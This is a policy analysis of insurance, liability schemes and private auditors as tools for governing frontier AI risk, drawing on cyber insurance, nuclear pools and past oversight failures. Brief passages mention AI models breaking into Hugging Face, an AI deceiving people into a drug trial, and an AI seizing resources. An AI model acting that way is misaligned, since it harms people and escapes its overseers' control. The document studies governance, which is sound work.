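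An even greater limitation is that liability insurers care only about harm their clients have to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers on frontier AI that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon and nobody can prove which model it was, the developer's insurer pays nothing. An insurer that foresaw this would have little reason to pay for safeguards against such misuse.

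Negligence law also gives insurers good reason to require established precautions but much less reason to invent new ones. Under current American law, according to an essay in Noema, developers are generally liable only if they skip well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm. A successful new safeguard could even become something courts expect of every developer, which would expose the insurer's other clients to lawsuits.

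Insurers may also find it cheaper to reduce their losses through legal tactics than through safety improvements. Trout describes cyber insurers that, after a breach, provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company. This avoided creating evidence of negligence but made it harder for the company to fix the weakness. Trout recommends transparency rules and no-fault liability for catastrophes, under which victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The insurer could then save money only by preventing harm or by disputing what caused it.

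Compulsory insurance would probably not replace auditors. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers have found it hard to cover frontier AI because they have no trusted third party to evaluate catastrophic risks. CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) partly so that insurers can rely on them. Insurers would then depend on the same small group of experts as everyone else.

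Having the insurer hire the auditor would still help. An insurer could lose millions over an auditor's mistakes, so it would have little reason to keep a lenient one. This arrangement seems to be the best version of the proposal, though it would work better for harms that often lead to lawsuits, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, than for rare catastrophes.

### What cyber insurance achieved

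Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers can act as regulators. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can control their clients' risks, sometimes better than governments can. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers control risks much less often than this theory suggests.

The history of older kinds of insurance supports both sides. Trout notes that American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90 per cent over the twentieth century, with help from crash ratings that insurers funded. But machines, roads and medicine improved over the same periods, so these figures can't show how much insurers contributed. Car insurers also lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory, which suggests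 they did not think lower premiums would be enough.

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison because the technology also changes quickly and insurers can't easily see a client's defences. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s and covered very little. As insurers excluded hacking and data breaches from their ordinary policies, a separate market developed to cover them, and it took about twenty years to mature. Large breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 finally gave insurers useful data on losses.

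Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied this record in 2025 for its lessons about AI and found that insurers had done little to regulate their clients. By CSIS's account of their work, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks. An insurer can save money by paying a $1 million ransom if restoring its client's systems would cost $3 million, even though the payment encourages criminals to attack others.

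More recent practice looks better. According to Trout, cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard across industry. That is plausible, but many companies would have adopted it anyway, and she gives no figures comparing companies whose insurers required it with similar companies whose insurers did not.

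Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable and that insurers control their loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. This shows they can price the risk well enough to stay in business, but it is weak evidence that they reduce it. An insurer that pays $6 million in claims on $10 million of premiums has a loss ratio of 60 per cent. If it doubles its prices and keeps its clients, the ratio falls to 30 per cent even if the insurer prevents no attacks. Semafor reports that cyber insurers did raise premiums and narrow their cover after heavy losses, and that they also made more use of data.

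Insurers can't simply apply their cyber requirements to AI either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally runs a company that wants to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, so she stands to gain if they need something new. But her claim makes sense, since requiring a second proof of identity doesn't stop a chatbot from giving a customer dangerous advice.

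On this record, insurers can spread a precaution that is cheap, already widely known and easy for an outsider to check. The record gives much less reason to expect them to discover how to make frontier models safe. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require standardised data on AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect it. CSIS wants a federal database for this purpose, modelled on the system pilots use to report near misses.

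### Exclusions and specialist cover

Many businesses already have some insurance against AI losses because their ordinary policies do not mention AI and so cover losses from it like any others. Lawyers call this "silent AI". A July 2026 report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI found that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover that nobody had priced, and insurers will not police a risk they have not noticed.

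Insurers are trying to remove this cover. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were among the first to ask American state regulators for permission to exclude AI. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer could refuse to pay merely because somebody alleged that AI was involved. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and by April regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

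Those approvals let insurers apply the exclusions when policies come up for renewal, or only to clients they are worried about. They do not mean that most businesses have lost their cover, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

Many insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office, which is owned by the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the office introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, the standard cover for businesses against claims of injury or property damage. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's description of each exclusion.

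| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The broadest form applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained model that can create content such as text, images or code. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects a new generation of disputes over what such exclusions cover. For example, a ladder might collapse because a worker followed faulty assembly instructions that one of the manufacturer's employees had drafted with a chatbot and then edited. The manufacturer would say the employee's mistake caused the injury, and the insurer would say the injury arose out of AI. Because AI now writes so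 much software, an insurer might make the same argument about almost any product that contains a computer.

John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). ISO is already drafting more exclusions, this time for AI agents. It confirmed this eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

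Some insurers see an opportunity in the gap. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The insurer and its client agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. These targets are close to the numerical outcomes that Hadfield and Clark want governments to set, except that the insurer and client choose the number. This kind of insurance suits software that screens mortgage applications much better than it suits a frontier model with millions of uses.

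Armilla AI covers errors and regulatory violations up to $25 million per client, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. In March 2026 HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small and medium businesses. *The coverage gap* gives one of HSB's examples, in which a chatbot writes a guide to installing an appliance and the customer's home floods. AXA XL added AI cover to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. A business that only uses ChatGPT would not qualify, perhaps because an underwriter can inspect a client's own model much more easily than another company's.

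These insurers have reason to ask about AI safety, and underwriters at Beazley now ask clients structured questions about how they govern AI. But most of these insurers' clients use AI rather than build frontier models. A hospital can explain how its staff check a chatbot's advice, but it can't tell an underwriter whether the developer's safeguards against bioweapons work.

### How frontier developers insure themselves

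Frontier developers' contracts mostly prevent AI users from passing their losses on to developers, which limits how much pressure on users reaches developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS says Anthropic offers comparable terms. Under such terms, a customer that pays $300,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $300,000. A developer's insurer has little reason to worry about losses that the contract leaves with the customer.

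The main exception is intellectual property, because the leading developers promise to defend customers against infringement claims. People who have no contract with a developer can also sue it for the full amount of their losses. Insurers therefore have more reason to scrutinize a developer's use of copyrighted books, over which people have already won large sums, than many of the dangers that safety researchers study.

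Frontier developers buy some insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, though Semafor notes that people disputed the figure. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case brought by authors. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not pay the whole sum. In the same filing, made in October 2026 before its public share sale, Anthropic said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

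Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Google, Meta and Microsoft have used them for some cyber and platform risks. A captive can set money aside and buy further cover from outside insurers. But the parent's executives could overrule a captive that refused to insure a risky model, so it can't provide independent oversight. A law that required insurance but accepted captives would let developers supervise themselves.

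A mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, might do better. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one for frontier developers, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. If six equal members shared a $60 million loss, each would pay $10 million, so each would have a direct interest in stopping the others from being careless. Having to follow the same standards would also give members less reason to undercut one another on safety.

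The members would still be competitors, and none would want its rivals to read its training records, so the mutual would need inspectors who could keep their findings from the companies that owned it. The members might also agree on standards that were too weak, or on expensive ones that kept smaller companies out. Trout argues that no single developer would control the board and that American law already shields insurers from much antitrust action, though not if they organise a boycott.

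A mutual would have no shareholders to please and fewer rivals to undercut it, which deals with some of the worst problems of ordinary insurance. But all its money would come from the same few developers, and one large enough disaster could bankrupt both the mutual and the developer that caused it.

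## Losses too large for private insurance

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster. The expected harm is $2 million a year. If the developer's policy has a $50 million limit, its insurer expects to pay only $100,000 a year, so the premium reflects one twentieth of the expected harm. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $1 million a year of expected harm but save the insurer only $50,000 a year. A safeguard that shrank the disaster from $1 billion to $200 million would save the insurer nothing, because the insurer would still owe the full $50 million.

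Higher limits would help up to a point. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that private insurers have never covered a single company for more than about $20 billion. By comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

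### Why insurers avoid catastrophes

Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Cyber cover became easier to buy as incidents accumulated, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), but a similar record for AI would require catastrophes to happen first.

Trout's review of past disasters suggests that insurers can price a rare danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, but do very badly with dangers they have not considered. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Chicago's O'Hare Airport later paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Life insurers, which plan for epidemics, coped fairly well with Covid-19, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

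AI could also cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will hardly ever see more than twenty. If all the clients use the same model and a single flaw would trigger all their claims, the insurer instead has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive a bad year.

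Some developers may be judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. A company worth $30 billion loses everything whether it causes $30 billion of damage or $300 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. In 2025 Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay a $20 billion judgment but that many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to pay it by raising money from investors, and both have grown much larger since.

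Trout came to doubt that this was the main problem. He guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they are racing for a market they consider far more valuable. If he is right, larger policies would make developers safer mainly through the conditions insurers attach.

Payment would be impossible after the very worst disasters. Human extinction would leave no one to file a claim, and a lesser catastrophe might still leave no working courts or solvent insurers.

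### How American nuclear insurance works

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when power companies would not build reactors without affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how the scheme now pays for an accident:

1. The operator of each large nuclear plant must have $500 million of liability cover. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers, sells it for an average of about $1.5 million a year per site.
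2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, all the operators share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that makes about $15 billion available.
3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, each operator can owe a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress must decide whether to provide more relief.

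If an accident caused $4 billion of damage, for example, private insurers would pay the first $500 million. Reactor operators would pay the other $3.5 billion, or about $37 million for each of 95 reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations limits these payments to $24,714,000 per reactor a year, so operators would take two years to pay. They would need more than six years to pay the full $15 billion.

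Operators must show every year that they could pay, for instance with a letter of credit. If an operator refuses to pay after an accident, the Commission can pay on its behalf, claim the operator's property as security and eventually revoke its licence. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that every large reactor owes an equal share, so a careful operator pays as much per reactor as a careless one.

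Europe relies more on governments. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention provides for at least €700 million from private insurance, at least €500 million from national governments and at least €300 million from a group of governments together.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of the American nuclear scheme for AI. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap. But six developers paying $158 million each would raise less than $1 billion. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to promise $2.5 billion.

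### Whether it made reactors safer

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect plants, and charges more for plants that do badly. Its ratings correlate with the government's safety reports, which suggests the insurers can tell good plants from bad ones. However, they were already insuring plants when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Nobody can say whether there would have been more accidents without them.

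Operators started inspecting each other seriously only after that accident. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares its findings with members. They also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to join INPO and uses the inspections to set premiums. When one company ignored warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and to the government, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. Trout concludes that mutuals are probably better than ordinary insurers at making an industry police itself.

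That conclusion may not carry over to AI, because the nuclear mutual covers damage to its members' own plants. An operator has a reason to protect a reactor worth billions, but a developer's data centres would be unharmed if a terrorist used its frontier model to make a weapon.

INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the government's. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits recent improvements to operators, INPO and a strong independent regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, and Claims Journal (2010) reported its co-chairman as saying that such a body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation. Nuclear power is therefore fairly good evidence for mutual inspection backed by a government that can close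 a plant, but weak evidence for insurance alone.

### Four ways to cover the largest AI losses

Trout would require the most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of private insurance against specific catastrophes. An insurer would then have to price the full $1 billion disaster in the first example. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the coverage limit, but he expects the market to fail above about $500 million. For cover beyond that, developers would have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to make insurers form a pool.

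Other proposals address losses that even this would not cover, or replace ordinary insurance altogether.

| Proposal | Who estimates the risk | If the estimate is too low | If the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government indemnity | Officials estimate the damage, and a panel of experts estimates the probability | Taxpayers carry risk that developers have not paid for | Developers overpay and may abandon useful models |
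| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, using an independent safety index | Investors lose more than they expected | Developers overpay or cannot sell the bonds |
| Shared liability | A formula in the law ranks developers by riskiness | A risky developer pays too little of a rival's bill | A safe developer pays too much of it |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Judges and juries, after a smaller accident | Developers have too little reason to prevent the catastrophe | A small accident could bankrupt a useful company |

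#### A government indemnity

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring developers to pay the government a fee for each large training run. In return, the government would cover the loss if the run caused a disaster. If experts thought a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be about $100 million.

The experts would include people from the developers, who know the most but have a reason to play down the danger. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. He would also pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If the group expects 10 per cent of respondents to say "1 in 10,000" and 20 per cent do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. Someone who believes that answer has reason to think others have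 seen the same evidence, and so expects to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most others do too.

This rewards honesty, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the fee should have been $1 billion, and people might not find out until the disaster happened. The fee would also have to reflect each developer's safeguards. Trout suggests basing it on computing power, but if the survey asked only about that, a developer's one way to lower its fee would be to train a smaller model.

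Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, and the government would contribute more to projects that several developers support. A project's total funding would be calculated by adding the square roots of the private contributions and squaring the result. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $16 million in total, including $12 million from the government, while a project with $4 million from a single developer would get no public money.

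#### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass hurricane and earthquake losses to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using them for AI. Investors might put $100 million into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets while the developer paid them interest. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the money would go towards compensating victims and the investors would lose it. Because the money would be set aside in advance, this compensation would not depend on an insurer's ability to pay.

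AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would demand a further four to six times that amount. The developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 per cent of the sum insured each year, or $10 million to $14 million for $100 million of cover. A nuclear site pays about 0.3 per cent for its private cover. Five developers each spending $10 million a year could together buy $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most half the cost of the $1 billion disaster.

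The contract also has to define a catastrophe. It could pay out when a court awards damages, but victims might wait years. It could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system seizing more than a set amount of resources, which would be faster but might not match the harm. Payment could also depend on total AI losses across the industry. That would avoid arguments over whose model was responsible, but a careless developer would pay less of the cost of its own failures. AI Frontiers suggests setting money aside when the event occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

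Safer developers would pay a lower interest rate, based on an independent index that relies on evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds, this would suggest the danger was greater than developers had assumed. Investors might also refuse because they did not want to lose money on the bonds just as an AI disaster lowered the value of their technology shares.

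#### Shared liability

If a frontier developer could not pay for all the damage it caused, Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay the rest. For example, if the damage came to $100 billion and the developer could pay $40 billion, the others would owe $60 billion, divided by a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer.

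The responsible developer would normally have to use up its own money before its rivals paid, to limit moral hazard. Friedman also considers letting them pay sooner, because bankruptcy could put a developer's models and staff in worse hands. The rivals' payments could then be loans that the developer had to repay.

One advantage is that nobody has to estimate the chance of a disaster beforehand. But Friedman's suggested factors mostly measure a developer's size, so a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one. The rivals might also struggle to pay if the disaster had wrecked confidence in the whole industry. They would owe nothing unless a court first held the responsible developer liable.

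Nuclear power offers a discouraging precedent. Congress created the operators' shared pool in 1975, but Trout points out that the operators did not set up an effective way to police each other until after Three Mile Island. The prospect of a bill that might never come was apparently not enough to make them do so earlier.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In an example from his *Your AI Breaks It?*, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. A court would make the developer compensate those harmed. Because a system that deceives people could also have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

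The size of the catastrophe that damages could account for depends on how often near misses occur. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a court could set damages for each near miss at a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. Under Trout's $20 billion ceiling, damages could then account for a catastrophe costing up to $20 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $200 billion. Weil accepts that his proposal would do little about disasters that are likely to come without warning.

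Developers could also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil proposes awarding the largest damages when precautions against the small harm would also make the catastrophe less likely. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would find it very hard to judge whether they would. Trout adds that such damages might be unconstitutional, and that developers might consider it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on better safeguards.

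### Whether a cap or guarantee is a subsidy

A cap on liability can leave other people to pay for an industry's risks. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $216 billion of harm, and the law caps its liability at $16 billion. Victims or taxpayers then bear an expected loss of $20 million a year. The government could offset this subsidy by charging the developer $20 million a year. If the developer halved the chance of harm, the fee should fall to $10 million.

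A flat fee would compensate taxpayers without rewarding precautions. The government once charged nuclear operators for indemnity at a fixed rate based on each plant's maximum power, so running a plant more safely did not lower its fee. The government would also have to save some of the fees to pay victims from them. If it spent them all on safety research, taxpayers would still have to cover the disaster.

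Trout argues that a liability cap takes little from victims, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. If insurance is compulsory and the cap is well above the developer's own wealth, victims could even receive more. The argument holds for a start-up worth $20 billion. But for a company worth trillions, a cap of $200 billion, a figure Trout mentions, could greatly reduce what victims would otherwise receive.

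Weil rejects a nuclear-style cap on liability because he wants liability to prevent catastrophes as well as compensate victims. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe but that nobody has comparable rules for frontier AI. Kierans and colleagues think caps could be useful as a reward for developers that adopt rigorous safety standards, though they note that a cap does not limit the harm itself.

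Governments can't credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let an essential industry collapse, so developers already benefit from an unspoken guarantee and pay nothing for it. Refusing to offer a formal guarantee would not end this subsidy. Charging even a rough fee would be an improvement if the fee rose and fell with the risk, though developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for a low one.

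## How private oversight has performed elsewhere

Private inspectors in nuclear power work alongside a government that can close a plant. Private overseers in other industries have often had much weaker supervision, and several failed badly. This section compares the cases by asking who chose and paid the overseer, who checked its work, what it could lose by doing that work badly, and whether its verdicts matched the harm that followed.

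| Case | Who chose and paid the overseer | Who checked it | What it could lose | Did its verdicts match later harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies before 2008 | The seller of the bond | A federal agency that could not review rating methods | Mainly its reputation | No; many top-rated bonds became junk |
| Boeing staff acting for the aviation regulator | Boeing | About 45 officials for about 1,500 staff | Their employer's goodwill, if they were strict | No; two crashes killed 346 people |
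| TÜV Rheinland and PIP breast implants | PIP | German authorities | Its right to certify, and possibly damages | No; it missed a long-running fraud |
| New York City's bias audits | The employer or the software's seller | The city checks employers rather than auditors | Future clients | Unknown |
| Shared audits of medical devices | The manufacturer, from an approved list | Regulators from five countries | Its place on the list | Hard to tell from audit results alone |
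| Legal regulators in England and Wales | Lawyers pay, but mostly cannot choose | A public board | Fines or loss of approval | Mixed |

### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the safest grade. Investors used to buy ratings by subscription. In 1970 the agencies began charging the issuer, the company or bank selling the bond, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee. A bank selling a bond backed by home loans could choose among Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, so an agency that refused to rate the bond AAA risked losing the fee for that bond and for all the bank's later ones.

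The three largest credit rating agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because they rated more complex securities. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that Moody's and S&P had let Wall Street influence their analysis "for the money".

The law required many banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, so these investors, like the issuers, wanted high ratings and had less reason to ignore those from a lenient agency. The Senate report lists this among the causes of inflated ratings. A rule that makes a private certificate compulsory can make both buyer and seller care more about having the certificate than about its accuracy.

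Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* records that by 2010 they had cut many of the AAA ratings to junk. Some of the original ratings were honest mistakes about new kinds of loans with little history. But Insurance Journal (2011) reported that internal documents showed the two agencies had ignored their own warnings about the mortgage market. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agencies gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and related securities in the first two weeks of July 2007. The mass downgrades began on 10 July, when Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds.

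A statute barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervised the credit rating agencies, from overseeing their methods. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005, put the lack of SEC oversight first among the causes of the failure (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010). But the SEC might not have used a wider power well. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, later admitted that the SEC had wrongly assumed AAA-rated securities would remain easy to sell, according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*.

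The agencies also had little to fear from lawsuits. American courts had mostly treated ratings as constitutionally protected opinions, and an SEC rule exempted the agencies from the liability that accountants face for statements in a bond's prospectus. Congress removed that exemption in 2010. The agencies then refused to let issuers print ratings in prospectuses. Sales of some new bonds stalled because SEC rules required the ratings, so the SEC waived the requirement. When a market depends on a private overseer, the overseer can avoid liability by withholding its work.

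Rating agencies did eventually face some penalties. In 2012 an Australian court held S&P liable to local councils that had lost most of their money on an AAA-rated product. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the US government and several states, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. By then the ratings were about a decade old, and most of the managers who had profited from them had had plenty of time to leave.

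Congress did little to change who pays for ratings. The Senate subcommittee suggested that the SEC rank agencies by accuracy, which resembles the bonus for accuracy that worked for Gujarat's pollution auditors. Going back to subscriptions paid by investors would remove the conflict of interest but might not produce good ratings. The agencies failed to foresee the collapse in bond prices that began in 1929, when investors still paid for ratings.

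### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, because it has too few engineers to check every component. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that did this work, and Boeing selected and paid them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, according to a September 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee.

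The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not learn about this change in time. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

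The House committee blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for failing to supervise the company. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to compensate its airline customers.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What are regulatory markets*, Hadfield and Clark use the Boeing case to show what goes wrong without a regulator overseeing the private regulators. But the FAA already had that job and the legal power to do it. A law naming a supervisor would not have fixed the FAA's problems, which were too few staff (roughly one supervisor for every 33 Boeing employees in the unit) and a lack of information that Boeing had.

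The case also differs from a regulatory market because the overseers were the manufacturer's own employees rather than a separate firm with other clients. Losing one developer's goodwill would harm a private regulator less than losing a job would harm an engineer, unless that developer supplied most of the regulator's income. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and banned manufacturers from interfering with them. Keeping delegation was probably the realistic choice, since the FAA could not quickly have hired enough engineers to do all the work itself.

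### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material it had declared. PIP needed a certificate from a notified body to sell the implants in Europe, so it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which assessed its quality system and design documents.

According to a 2017 European Court of Justice judgment, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The woman who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

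French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. A British government review in 2012 found that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a significant long-term risk to health.

The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the woman's claim against TÜV Rheinland, but a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent.

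TÜV Rheinland missed the fraud, but was also a victim of it. A certifier that assumes its client is honest will often miss a deliberate lie. Brundage and colleagues accept that the first two of their four levels of AI audit have the same weakness. European law has since partly addressed it in medical devices by requiring certifiers to test samples and make at least one unannounced visit every five years, though a manufacturer could still do a great deal undetected between visits.

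### New York City's bias audits

The nearest precedent in AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. They have to hire the auditor themselves, as *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) describes.

The auditor calculates how often the software selects people from each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by that of the most selected group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio for auditors to enforce, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

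#### Few audits, and what they left out

Early compliance with New York City's law on AI hiring tools looked poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that weighs the software's score no more heavily than an interview can conclude that it needs no audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with published audits by September 2024.

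Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding the audits that did exist. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. Three firms had written more than half of the reports. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the public could no longer compare the two.

Employers did publish unfavourable results. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. The greater problem was that many results were weak evidence of how the software treated real applicants. The law allowed test data when an employer had too little data of its own, and one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Employers could also rely on data pooled from other companies that used the same software in different ways. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability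 and Back*, point out that the city let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Suppose 25 more people had applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 25 were women and the software rejected them, it would have advanced 40 of 125 women, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If it advanced all 25, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for each group in the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group, and when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28 per cent.

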